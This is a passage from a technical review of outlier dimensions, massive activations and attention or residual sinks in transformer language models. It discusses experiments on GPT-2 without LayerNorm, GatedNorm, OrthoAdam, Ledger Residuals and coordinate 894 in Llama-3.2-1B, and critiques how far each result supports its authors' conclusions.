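| GPT-2 Medium, no LayerNorm | 2.53 | 0.034 |
| GPT-2 XL, original | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| GPT-2 XL, no LayerNorm | 2.381 | 0.025 |

(The paper prints the first calibration error as 0.0019, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.)

GPT-2 Medium became clearly overconfident without LayerNorm. Its entropy fell by 0.33, and the three neurons account for roughly a quarter of that, since ablating them in the original model lowers entropy by only about 0.09. Some of the rest may come from fine-tuning, since fine-tuning GPT-2 XL with LayerNorm in place made it more confident than removing LayerNorm did. Baroni and colleagues also report that ablating the top three entropy neurons in GPT-2 XL shifted its confidence in the opposite direction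 from the smaller models.

In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three neurons in the fine-tuned control brought its entropy to about 2.785, the same level as in the model without LayerNorm, but the two losses still differed by about 0.06. The models were therefore equally confident on average but differed in how much probability they gave the correct tokens. Baroni and colleagues conclude that losing these neurons explains only part of the overconfidence.

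Another part may come from losing an upper limit on the logits. With RMSNorm and no output bias, a token's logit can never exceed $\sqrt d\,\lVert w_t\rVert$ in magnitude, however long the residual stream vector becomes. LayerNorm imposes a similar limit, apart from its bias. A fixed denominator imposes none. On the unfiltered version of The Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. Three texts out of 10,000 caused nearly all of the increase. They contain characters, such as tabs and form feeds, that are missing from the fine-tuning data. After these characters, the loss on single tokens reached hundreds of thousands or more, which requires logits that differ by a similar amount.

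Direct logit attribution treats the denominator as fixed. For the attention heads of the original GPT-2 Small, its estimates differed from the true effect of removing each head by 49% of the average effect. In the version without LayerNorm, the difference was zero. The denominator therefore matters for ordinary attention heads as well as for entropy neurons.

Baroni and colleagues found that the first token's massive activation largely disappeared without LayerNorm, though they did not measure outlier dimensions. In GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector grows to about 3,600 with LayerNorm but stays between about 300 and 500 without it. The proportion of attention heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell much less, from 55% to 45%. The fine-tuning loss included a penalty for uneven vector lengths, but the lengths also became more even in runs without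 this penalty.

### An uncertainty coordinate in a small GPT-2-style model

Neurons can also signal uncertainty through a single coordinate. Larry Dial described an example in a LessWrong post. The post dates from 2024 or later, since the model was trained on FineWeb, a web text dataset released that year.

The model has 768 coordinates, 11 layers and no output bias. Over 600 training steps, its loss fell from 10.8, the value for a uniform guess, to 3.6. By then, coordinates 275, 573 and 360 were much larger in magnitude on average than any others after the final normalization. Coordinate 275 was negative at almost every position, which favoured common tokens because of its entries in the token vectors.

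Dial tested how well the model could express token frequencies by searching for the hidden state whose logits best reproduce them. The best possible loss against the token frequencies is 7.66, and the fitted state reached 7.73. Roughly half of the state's magnitude was in coordinate 275 (negative), a quarter in 360 (negative) and a quarter in 573 (positive). The search could use all 768 coordinates, so these three alone would probably give a loss slightly above 7.73.

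The three coordinates favour different kinds of frequent token:

| Coordinate | Tokens it favours relative to the others | Likely context |
|---|---|---|
| 275 | The comma, "the", "and", "in" | Start of a word, within a document |
| 360 | "The", "A", "I", "In", with no space before them | Start of a document |
| 573 | Fragments such as "gorithm" and "umbnails" | Middle of a word |

At the start-of-document token, coordinate 360 has the largest magnitude of all 768 coordinates, while coordinate 275 is slightly positive. The default prediction therefore depends on the context even before there is evidence about a particular next token.

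Some neurons in the last feed-forward layer write mostly to coordinate 275. In Dial's interpretation, neurons that activate on a specific fact can make the coordinate less negative, which signals certainty, and neurons that activate on an ambiguous context can make it more negative, which signals doubt. This would be mixing, as defined earlier, because a larger magnitude both adds to the default tokens' logits and shrinks the other terms. The shrinkage is small unless the coordinate is very large in magnitude. It is 7% when the coordinate is −10 after normalization and 31% when it is −20. The post includes no ablation, so it does not separate the two effects or show how much the predictions depend on either.

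Dial suggests that the coordinate develops partly because the model lacks an output bias, which could store the token frequencies directly. This fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 keeps much of its token-frequency information in its final LayerNorm bias. The original GPT-2 also has an extreme coordinate, 447, but its role is different. Dial notes in a comment that it reaches about 3,000 only at the first position, which makes it a massive activation.

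### How coordinate 275 grew from the embedding of "the"

Dial uses a toy model with no layers to explain how the coordinate arises. The model predicts the next digit from the current one. The digits are independent, and 9 is ten times as common as 0. The logit of digit $t$ is $z_t=\sum_k a_k b_{tk}$, where the values $a_k$ belong to the input digit and the weights $b_{tk}$ to the output digit. The input values start out random, and the output weights start at zero.

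With one coordinate, the input value becomes a constant and the output weights learn the digit frequencies. With two coordinates, both share the work. But if the first coordinate starts at 10 for every input, it learns the frequencies alone and the output weights at the second stay at zero. The gradient of the loss $L$ shows why:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_{tk}}=(p_t-y_t)\,a_k ,$$

where $y_t$ is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. If $a_k$ has the same sign for every input, the gradients for a pattern that applies to all inputs add up. If its sign varies, they mostly cancel. Size matters too, because a gradient step changes the logit by an amount proportional to $a_k^2$. A coordinate with the value 10 therefore learns 100 times as fast as one with the value 1, and once it has fitted the frequencies, the others have nothing left to learn. When Dial added the rule that 9 always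 follows 3, the first coordinate still handled the common pattern and the second contributed more to the exception.

In the full model, the process that makes a coordinate large starts with the random embedding of "the", whose most extreme entry, −3.72, happens to be at coordinate 275. Because "the" makes up 3.4% of the training text, this entry contributes about −0.12 to the coordinate's average of −0.22, which is among the furthest from zero in the model.

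1. At the first training step, the layers still output zero and only the token vectors used for scoring can learn. Tokens that follow "the" become more similar to its embedding, so their entries at coordinate 275 fall. About 9,000 of the 50,000 tokens have lower entries after this step, and these tend to be the common ones.
2. At the second step, the feed-forward neurons learn to push the residual stream towards the token vectors of likely next tokens. Common tokens dominate this signal and now have negative entries at 275, so the neurons push the coordinate down at 98% of positions.
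3. The coordinate is now negative almost everywhere, not just at "the". The next update therefore lowers the entries of common tokens in general, which strengthens the push in the next round.

The account explains well why one direction comes to hold the token frequencies, but it is less convincing about why that direction lies on a coordinate axis. The starting signal is the whole embedding of "the", and an entry of −3.72 accounts for less than 2% of its squared length. Under plain gradient descent, the same feedback would work equally well along a direction that mixes all 768 coordinates. Something must favour the axes, and experiments by Caples and Neuhaus suggest it is Adam's separate scaling of each coordinate. The toy model can't answer this question, because starting one coordinate at 10 already singles out an axis.

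The history is also a reconstruction. If it is right, setting the embedding of "the" to zero at coordinate 275 before training should make a different coordinate become the outlier, or at least slow the growth at 275. The post does not report such a run.

### Constant in large models, variable in a small one

Coordinate 275 appears to change with the model's confidence, while Macocco and colleagues found a nearly constant push towards frequent tokens in five much larger models. The evidence for a variable coordinate is weaker. Stolfo and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a peer-reviewed conference, whereas Dial's case study is a forum post about one family of small models whose training stopped after 600 steps. Coordinates can change roles later in training, since most of Pythia-12B's early outlier dimensions were no longer outliers by the end.

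The two findings may also be compatible. If an outlier raises the logit of "the" by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, its effect looks like a constant with some noise. But a change of one standard deviation multiplies the odds in favour of "the" by 2.7, which is enough to adjust confidence.

The choice of positions could also hide some of the variation. Macocco and colleagues recorded one position per passage, always after 100 complete words, so their data include no positions at the start of a document or in the middle of a word, where coordinates 360 and 573 seem to take over from 275.

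To compare the two kinds of model, we could measure the push at every position, using the log-frequency pattern $v$ from the study of token frequency neurons. For a set $O$ of outlier dimensions,

$$F=\sum_{i\in O}\beta_i h_i,\qquad \beta_i=\frac{\sum_t v_t\,u_{ti}}{\sum_t v_t^2}.$$

$F$ is the amount of this pattern that the outliers add to the logits. If they added exactly the log frequencies, $F$ would be 1. The next step is to compare $F$ with the entropy of the prediction that the remaining coordinates give on their own. The normalization denominator should stay fixed, because larger outliers would otherwise shrink the remaining logits and raise their entropy. A constant contribution from the outliers would give the same $F$ at every level of entropy, while an uncertainty signal would make $F$ rise with entropy. Mean ablation of the same dimensions would then show whether that variation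 improves the predictions, especially in contexts where the model is confident and wrong.

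## Training models without outlier dimensions

A trained model's weights are adapted to its outlier dimensions, so removing those dimensions can damage it even if another model could have been trained to work without them. Researchers avoid this problem by training models with a different architecture or optimizer, checking whether outliers still form, and comparing the resulting models.

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, the Qwen team used such experiments to test a hypothesis called outlier-driven rescaling. It proposes that an outlier increases the shared denominator of a normalization, which shrinks all the other values. The normalization is softmax for attention sinks and RMSNorm for residual sinks (coordinates that stay large across most tokens).

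Most runs used a 2-billion-parameter model with 2,048 coordinates, trained on 120 billion tokens. Many runs included the attention gate described earlier, so their remaining outliers were mainly residual sinks.

| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard, Dynamic Tanh instead of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 |
| Standard, clipped at 10 or 100 | – | diverged |
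| Standard, clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated, Dynamic Tanh | 32 | 2.041 |
| Gated, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated, clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Gated, PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated, GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

The paper gives one loss per configuration and no error bars, so a difference of 0.001 or 0.002 means little.

### Replacing or removing normalization

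Replacing the standard model's RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh, which has no shared denominator, reduced the largest activation from 6,000 to 73 but raised the loss by 0.252, which is a 29% increase in perplexity. The paper gives the rise as 0.259, but that is the difference from the gated model. The Qwen team conclude that rescaling is essential for stable training and good performance.

Differences in learning rate complicate this conclusion. The RMSNorm models trained at a peak rate of 0.0043, while the Dynamic Tanh model converged only at 0.0005. With the attention gate, Dynamic Tanh worked best at 0.002, and its loss was only 0.084 above that of the gated RMSNorm model. The gate cannot restore rescaling in the residual stream's normalizations, so about two thirds of the original gap must have come from attention or the learning rate.

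Other models do well without normalization. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) introduces a transformer block that has no normalization and strongly scales down what each layer adds to the residual stream. In experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters, the block greatly reduced outliers without slowing training. With SOAP, an optimizer that doesn't scale each parameter separately as Adam does, the model reached a perplexity of 14.71, compared with 16.00 for a normalized model trained with Adam. Because the two models differ in both block and optimizer, the better score may not be due to the block. Without normalization, there is no shared denominator for an outlier to increase, so outlier-driven rescaling can't be essential to every good transformer, although the Qwen team's title and Qiu's later talk both use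 that word.

Adding a normalization can increase outliers. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, studied models that use a second softmax to mix the outputs of earlier layers. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the second softmax raised kurtosis from about 3 to between 50 and 70 in most layers. The size of this rise is uncertain because 3 is surprisingly low for a model in which Mao and colleagues found massive activations. Luo, Dai and colleagues then let both softmaxes assign some weight to nothing, which cut kurtosis by 96% on average across three models.

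### Clipping the residual stream

Clipping keeps the normalization but caps large values in the residual stream. In the standard model, training diverged with caps of 10 and 100. A cap of 1,000 caused frequent loss spikes and raised the final loss by 0.006. With the attention gate, even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. The Qwen team infer that most of the instability comes from disrupting attention, and they take the remaining 0.003 as evidence that residual sinks also contribute.

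However, a cap on absolute values doesn't limit how large a coordinate is relative to the others, which determines the amount of rescaling. In a vector of 2,048 entries, a value of 10 shrinks the other coordinates by 2% if their typical size is 1, but by 59% if it is 0.1. A model with a cap can therefore keep some rescaling by making the other coordinates smaller. Clipping also harms the model directly, because it discards whatever later layers add to a coordinate at the cap and blocks the gradient through the capped value. The 0.003 could come from either effect.

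The Qwen team also limited outliers less directly, by changing the feed-forward layers. These layers normally use SwiGLU, a gated unit whose swish function (also called SiLU) has no upper limit. Replacing swish with a sigmoid, which stays between 0 and 1, reduced the largest activation from 6,000 to 1,300 but raised the loss by 0.011. When the model also had the attention gate, the same replacement lowered the loss by 0.002. The increase in loss disappeared without any change to the residual stream's normalizations, which again suggests that it had more to do with attention than with residual sinks.

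### Moving large values into a parameter

PreAffine multiplies each coordinate by a learned number $\lambda_i$ before RMSNorm:

$$h_i=\frac{g_i\,\lambda_i x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j}(\lambda_j x_j)^2}} .$$

PreAffine's only new effect is to make each coordinate's weight in the denominator learnable. In the numerator, $g_i$ and $\lambda_i$ act together as a single gain, which $g_i$ could already provide alone.

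PreAffine reduced the largest activation in the gated 2-billion-parameter model from 2,800 to 640 and lowered the loss by 0.003. The Qwen team also tried it in a 24.6-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The residual sink at coordinate 304 disappeared, and the largest activation fell from 1,960 to 988.

At coordinate 1326, the model with PreAffine learned a $\lambda$ of 7.19 and a gain of 0.06, so the coordinate is scaled by 7.19 in the denominator but only by 0.43 in the numerator. This is the paper's most direct evidence that training makes use of the denominator. The only new effect of $\lambda$ is on the denominator, and the model learned an extreme value for it while suppressing the coordinate's own contribution.

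The outliers also seem to move into the parameter gradually. In the large model with PreAffine, activations surged during the first 10% of training and then quickly shrank. The Qwen team suggest that $\lambda$ was at first too small to do the rescaling on its own.

### A gate after each normalization

GatedNorm adds an explicit gate after each normalization. With $y$ as the output of RMSNorm, it computes

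$$y'=\sigma\!\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\text{swish}(W_{\text{down}}\,y)\big)\odot y .$$

$W_{\text{down}}$ compresses the vector to 16 numbers, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands them back to full length. The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns each result into a factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies the matching coordinate. The factors depend on the whole vector, so they can differ from one token to the next.

In the gated 2-billion-parameter model, GatedNorm reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and lowered the loss by 0.006. It also lowered the loss by 0.003 to 0.007 in models with linear attention, mixed attention and sigmoid feed-forward units. Each improvement is small, but noise is unlikely to explain all four.

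The Qwen team then compared the methods in two mixture-of-experts models, one with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, and one with 24 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. The table gives average scores on eleven tests of knowledge, science and mathematics, coding and multilingual ability. All the models have gated attention. SmoothQuant shifts large scales from activations to weights before quantization.

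| Model and number format | No addition | PreAffine | GatedNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 16-bit | 41.73 | 42.85 | 43.11 |
| 24B, 16-bit | 52.71 | 52.99 | 54.79 |
| 24B, 4-bit | 50.89 | 49.84 | 53.43 |
| 24B, 4-bit with SmoothQuant | 51.23 | 50.23 | 53.56 |

One test, MATH, accounts for over a third of GatedNorm's gain in the 24-billion-parameter model. The score on it rose from 53.92 to 62.70.

Most of GatedNorm's lead at 4 bits was already there at 16 bits, so the 4-bit results are weaker evidence about outliers than they seem. With SmoothQuant, quantization lowered GatedNorm's score by 1.23 points and that of the model with no addition by 1.48. PreAffine lost 2.76 points even though it had removed the residual sink. Evidently, removing large values from the residual stream doesn't always make a model easier to quantize.

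### The gain on the outlier at the final normalization

The Qwen team concludes, mainly from the gain of only 0.004 at coordinate 304, that residual sinks rescale other coordinates and contribute little themselves. With 2,048 coordinates, that gain limits the value there to 0.18. With GatedNorm, the gain furthest from 1 is apparently 0.73, which suggests that such strong suppression is no longer necessary for any coordinate.

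The frequent-token findings depend on outlier dimensions that stay large after the final normalization. In Pythia-12B, these dimensions together add about 5 to the logit of "the". A single coordinate with a normalized value of 0.18 could add that much only if the matching entry in the token vector for "the" were about 28. A residual sink with such a small final gain could lower the model's confidence by shrinking the other coordinates, but it would hardly favour "the" directly.

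The paper does not establish which of these holds at the output. It describes the gain at coordinate 304 as far from 1 "across all layers" and plots the gains in the appendix, but neither the text nor the captions discuss the final normalization separately, which comes after the last layer. Both findings could be true of the same model, since small gains could suppress a coordinate before every attention and feed-forward layer while a larger final gain lets it reach the token vectors. Reporting the final gain at each residual sink would answer the question.

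The position of the gate also matters. The paper describes GatedNorm as following every normalization layer, which would include the final one. A gate there can scale the logits up or down in each context, so part of the lower loss could come from better-calibrated confidence. Training one model with a gate only at the final normalization and another with gates everywhere else would separate this effect from the effects of the other gates.

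### Whether the replaced outliers were gates

GatedNorm can replace outliers, but this does not prove that the outliers acted as gates, because GatedNorm is also more flexible than an outlier. A large coordinate shrinks all the others by the same factor, whereas GatedNorm computes a separate factor for each one. The added parameters make up only about 0.2% of the 2-billion-parameter model (the paper says 2%), and the Qwen team narrowed the feed-forward layers to compensate, but the added operation could still help the model.

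A simpler version of the gate, which multiplies the whole vector by a single factor, answers much of this objection. An outlier scales the other coordinates in the same way, and a factor of 0.5 has the same effect on them as an outlier that holds 75% of the squared length. This version reduced residual sinks about as much as GatedNorm did, but its loss stayed close to the baseline. GatedNorm's added flexibility can therefore explain its better performance, but it isn't needed to explain why the outliers shrank.

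Even this result does not show that the outliers varied with the context, as a gate must. A constant outlier can also be useful. If its value is $a$ and the other coordinates form a vector of length $R$, their length after RMSNorm, before the gain, is

$$\sqrt{d}\,\frac{R}{\sqrt{a^2+R^2}} .$$

Without an outlier, normalization always gives the coordinates a norm of $\sqrt d$, whatever their original norm $R$. With an outlier of size $a$ much larger than $R$, the norm of the other coordinates after normalization is almost proportional to $R$, so the outlier preserves information that normalization would otherwise remove. For example, with 2,048 coordinates and an outlier fixed at 100, coordinates with a typical size of 1 become 0.41, and coordinates with a typical size of 2 become 0.67.

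One could test for this by adding a learned constant to the denominator:

$$h_i=\frac{g_i\,x_i}{\sqrt{c^2+\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}} .$$

The constant acts like an unchanging outlier with a gain of zero. If residual sinks disappeared with the constant in place, a fixed value would be enough, just as a learned term in the softmax denominator is enough to remove attention sinks from real tokens. The model would probably need to vary the sinks if they remained. PreAffine does not show which is true, because its fixed multipliers preserve any variation in the coordinate.

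The Qwen team acknowledge that they did not investigate why training needs rescaling. In their large baseline model, outliers grew rapidly early in training and shrank as the learning rate fell, but with GatedNorm there was no early surge. This hints that outliers may have as much to do with how a model learns as with what it computes once trained.

### Large activations as a brake on gradients

A gate also changes the training gradients, so it could prevent outliers without replacing anything they do during inference. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) propose in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that massive activations grow because they limit gradients.

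Attention forms its output at position $t$ by adding up value vectors $v_s$ with weights $a_{ts}$. During training, gradients flow back through the same weights:

$$\nabla_{v_s}L=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,\nabla_{y_t}L ,$$

where $y_t$ is the output at position $t$ and $L$ is the loss. If each of 2,048 positions gives the first token 30% of its attention, the weights in the first token's sum add up to 614. For the other tokens, they average 0.7. The first token can therefore receive a much larger gradient, especially when the gradients from later positions point in similar directions. In models such as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues found that its gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. They call this a gradient sink.

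RMSNorm can weaken this gradient before it reaches the residual stream, because

$$\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert\le\frac{g_{\max}}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\,\lVert\nabla_h L\rVert .$$

If the residual vector becomes ten times as long, this upper limit falls to a tenth of its previous value. A massive activation at the first token can therefore keep a very large gradient from reaching earlier layers.

To test the idea, Chen and colleagues trained models with V-scale, which multiplies each value vector by

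$$\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2+C} .$$

V-scale mainly weakens gradients that pass through short value vectors, which are typical of attention sinks. In a 0.3-billion-parameter model, the first token's median gradient ratio fell from 40.3 to 5.6, and massive activations shrank while the attention sinks remained. Because V-scale also shortens the value vectors, the researchers trained a control model that applied V-scale only to the gradients and left the value vectors unchanged, and massive activations shrank in that model too.

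Outliers shrank in the control even though it added no gate to the computation that produces predictions, so replacement is weak evidence about function. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) applies the same reasoning to gated attention, where the gate weakens the gradient reaching the sink token from each later position. In Pythia-410M, gating reduced attention concentration, value gradients and massive activations together. GatedNorm may have a similar effect, since a factor below 1 also shrinks the gradient passing through it. However, the path through the gate adds another term to the gradient.

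The gradient account explains massive activations better than it explains residual sinks. Most tokens receive no concentrated gradient, yet a residual sink is large at most of them. V-scale's effect on such coordinates is unknown because Chen and colleagues measured the length of whole vectors. The account also does not explain why a few coordinates hold the large values, since any vector of the same length would give the same limit on the gradient. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* objects that the inequality gives a minimum size for keeping gradients small but no penalty for exceeding it, so it predicts neither a peak nor a later decline.

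### OrthoAdam and Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

Researchers have also trained models without outliers by changing the optimizer. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rule to the result and rotates the step back. Adam's per-coordinate scaling then no longer follows the model's own coordinates. The paper combined OrthoAdam with softmax-1, which works like a learnable attention sink but fixes the extra term in the denominator at 1, and with an RMSNorm with one gain for the whole vector.

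The table shows why the combination matters in a version of GPT-2 with 130 million parameters. All the models in it use RMSNorm.

| Optimizer | Softmax-1 | Gain | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | yes | single | 140.0 | 432 | 26.6 |
| OrthoAdam | yes | single | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | no | single | 323.0 | 726 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | yes | per coordinate | 380.9 | 737 | 26.7 |
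| SGD with momentum | yes | single | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |

With all three changes, kurtosis fell to 3 and perplexity hardly changed. At 1.4 billion parameters, kurtosis outside the first token also fell, from 352 to 3.0, while perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3.

The SGD-trained model in Caples and Neuhaus's experiment might have lacked outliers simply because it had learned less. The last row helps address this weakness, because its SGD model has few outliers and the lowest perplexity in the table, although it trained for eight times as long.

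Outliers returned when each coordinate had its own gain. This fits outlier-driven rescaling, because a model with separate gains can suppress an outlier's own contribution while keeping its effect on the normalization denominator. But separate gains also give the coordinate axes a special role, which OrthoAdam tries to avoid. Outliers also appeared with Adam and a single gain, so small per-coordinate gains can't be necessary for them.

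In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2025), Park, Lee and colleagues used a similar approach on a larger scale. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens with Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of scaling its entries separately. They also used a single gain in RMSNorm and added a learned projection to the embeddings. Excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. After 4-bit quantization, the model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. The training overhead was only 2%.

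Park and colleagues also found that attention sinks remained in the model without massive activations. Together with the V-scale results, this suggests that a model can have attention sinks without extreme values in the residual stream.

### Whether a rotated direction takes over

These models show that transformers can learn well without extreme coordinates. The function of those coordinates could still exist along a direction not aligned with any coordinate axis, as it does in a model rotated with *QuaRot*.

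A single gain does not prevent this, because a direction that has little effect through the weight matrices can still enlarge the normalization denominator, as with Stolfo and colleagues' entropy neurons. Park and colleagues say their embedding projection is meant to redistribute activation magnitudes, so such a direction could also still exist, spread across many coordinates.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, OrthoAdam and softmax-1 reduced the largest activation outside the first token from 7,051 to 132, averaged across layers. Unless Kaul and colleagues' model is unusually wide, they must have shortened the vectors as well as rotating them. Rotation preserves length, and a vector with no entry above 132 would need about 2,850 coordinates to reach a length of 7,051. GPT-2 XL, which is about the same size, has 1,600. But RMSNorm ignores overall length, so it could still rescale the other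 components of a shorter vector in the same way if the vector's proportions were unchanged.

To check whether another direction serves the function of the missing outlier dimensions, one could find the direction that holds the largest share of the residual vectors' squared length. In a model with 2,048 coordinates, a random direction would hold about 0.05%. If one direction held half of it at most tokens, one could test whether that direction rescales the rest by removing it first with the normalization denominator frozen and then with the denominator recomputed. If no such direction existed, the model would have learned to do without this kind of rescaling.

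*TWEO* (2026) proposes another way to train without outliers. It argues that extreme values are training artifacts because they arise independently of the input data, but a value can be independent of the data and still matter for prediction, as the final LayerNorm bias does in GPT-2 small.

### Ledger Residuals and a protected output stream

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, asked whether outliers arise because one residual stream has to serve as both a workspace and the final answer. His architecture, Ledger Residuals, separates the two. Layers can write to and erase from a working stream $D$, while an output stream $C$ only accumulates:

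$$C_\ell=C_{\ell-1}+c_\ell\,P(D_\ell).$$

Here $P$ is a learned map and $c_\ell$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that determines how much layer $\ell$ adds. By the end of training, the model computes its logits from $C$ alone.

The table shows results for 290-million-parameter models with similar perplexity. The ratio compares the coordinate with the largest average magnitude to the median coordinate. First-token concentration is the dominant coordinate's magnitude at the first token divided by its magnitude over all tokens.

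| Stream used for the logits | Ratio | First-token concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard residual stream | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard, with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Ledger output stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Ledger output stream, stronger sparsity penalty | 6.3 | 4.69 |

An outlier reappeared in the protected stream. Training the model to write to that stream less often only concentrated the outlier further on the first token. Vemula takes this as evidence that outliers have a function.

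Copying could also explain the result. The map $P$ starts as the identity, so it initially passes every coordinate of $D$ to the same coordinate of $C$. The outlier is at coordinate 22 in both streams, so the model may never have rebuilt it.

The experiment also provides little evidence about outlier dimensions that act on the logits. In the standard model, the dominant coordinate is about as large at the first token as elsewhere, so it resembles a residual sink more than a massive activation. The ledger model's output stream has a much weaker outlier, concentrated at the first token, where it cannot directly affect predictions at later positions. Perplexity was between 55.4 and 57.7 in all four models, so the smaller ratio did not clearly worsen it. These models seem undertrained, since Vemula's 160-million-parameter models reached a perplexity of about 41.

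A better test would block coordinate 22 from passing into the output stream. If the model needs an outlier in that stream, it should develop one at another coordinate.

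## Large coordinates that switch later computation on or off

In the strictest kind of gate, a switch, a large coordinate pushes a unit in a later layer across its threshold. Mao and colleagues traced massive activations (extreme values at particular tokens, often the first) to such a switch at a single coordinate. Tuomi found that the average direction of the residual stream keeps most feed-forward units switched off. Both effects occur well before the output, so they can change the logits only through later layers.

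### Coordinate 894 in Llama-3.2-1B

Mao and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B sequences of five randomly chosen tokens to rule out any effect of meaning. The feed-forward layer in the model's second layer pair produced massive activations only at the first token. In their main example, coordinate 894 of this layer's normalized input was 8.8 at the first token, where every other coordinate was below 2 in magnitude. At the other four tokens, coordinate 894 was between −0.8 and 1.0. They call coordinate 894 the massive activation gating channel.

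To test whether this coordinate triggers the massive activations, they fed the layer random vectors drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces a few very large values. Massive activations appeared in the output when they swapped the largest value into coordinate 894, but not when they swapped it into coordinate 0 or 1742. Making the tail heavier, which increased the largest input value, raised the largest output value from about 40 to about 400. The random vectors have nothing else in common with a real first token, so a large value at coordinate 894 seems to be enough to trigger massive activations. The test included only two control coordinates, but the layer's weights can be used to check all 2,048.

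### Quadratic growth and one dominant unit

This layer uses the same kind of SiLU-gated unit as the earlier switching example. Let $x$ be the value of the coordinate in question. Unit $j$ reads it with weights $a_j$ and $b_j$, and the other coordinates add fixed amounts $p_j$ and $q_j$ to the two readings. The unit's output is

$$\text{SiLU}(a_jx+p_j)\,(b_jx+q_j).$$

Mao and colleagues prove what happens as $x$ becomes very large and positive:

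1. If $a_j$ is positive, the first reading becomes large and positive. SiLU then returns it almost unchanged, so the first factor grows like $a_jx$.
2. If $a_j$ is negative, SiLU returns almost zero and the unit switches off.
3. The second factor grows like $b_jx$, so the output of each unit that stays on grows like $a_jb_jx^2$.

Each unit writes its output to the residual stream along its own column $o_j$ of the layer's output matrix. For large $x$, the layer's total output is therefore approximately

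$$x^2\sum_{j:\,a_j>0}a_jb_j\,o_j .$$

The theorem applies to every input coordinate of every layer of this type, but the weights single out coordinate 894. For this coordinate, unit 1417 alone accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the terms' squared lengths. Mao and colleagues scored all 2,048 coordinates by how concentrated these terms are, and 894 came first. Its score, converted from entropy into an effective number of units, is 1, while the average score converts to about 450. The column of unit 1417 has extreme entries at just the coordinates where the massive activations appear. A large value at coordinate 894 therefore makes the layer write one fixed pattern, whose strength grows with the square of that value.

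### Overwriting the coordinate

In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues ran ten ordinary sentences through the model and overwrote coordinate 894 at the first token, just before the feed-forward layer. They measured how much attention the first token received in the next layer. With the natural value of 8.8, it received 89% on average. With values of −7.5 or below, it received about 46%, and the massive activations disappeared. (Even attention spread equally over all visible tokens would give the first token 29% in a ten-token sentence, since early positions have few tokens to attend to.)

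The sharp drop looks like a switch, but the first token kept its 89% share of attention at every value of coordinate 894 from −2.5 upwards. This range includes zero and all the values the coordinate had at the ordinary tokens in the example, which produced no massive activations. The coordinate's value therefore cannot be the only difference between the first token and the rest. The first token's other coordinates may also push unit 1417 towards firing, or its attention share may stay high even when the massive activation is much smaller. Reading the layer's output with coordinate 894 set to zero would help to decide between these explanations. Writing 8.8 into coordinate 894 of an ordinary token in a real sentence would test the switch more directly than random vectors do.

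Coordinate 894 is also not an outlier dimension on this evidence, because its value is ordinary at most tokens.

### Six models and the near-identity dispute

Mao and colleagues repeated the search in five more models. In each, they chose the coordinate where the layer's average inputs for the first and second tokens differ most, but in QwQ-32B they skipped coordinates that already carried massive activations. The table counts layers from 1. Its last two columns compare all the units' first readings at the first token before and after SiLU.

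| Model | Layer | Coordinate | Sign of trigger | Main units | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 | + | 1417 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 310 | + | 10411, 7890 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | − | 5601, 3295, 3750 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | − | 11696, 1368 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 | − | 0, 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 717 | + | 2427, 198 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

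Finding a coordinate in every model is weak evidence, because a search for the largest difference always returns one. The columns of the listed units all have an absolute cosine similarity above 0.9 with the layer's actual output at the first token, which is stronger evidence. The random-input and overwriting tests cover only Llama-3.2-1B.

The last two columns bear on an earlier explanation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, observed that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged at the relevant tokens in Llama-2-7B. If so, each output coordinate $k$ with a massive activation is approximately

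$$y_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2 ,$$

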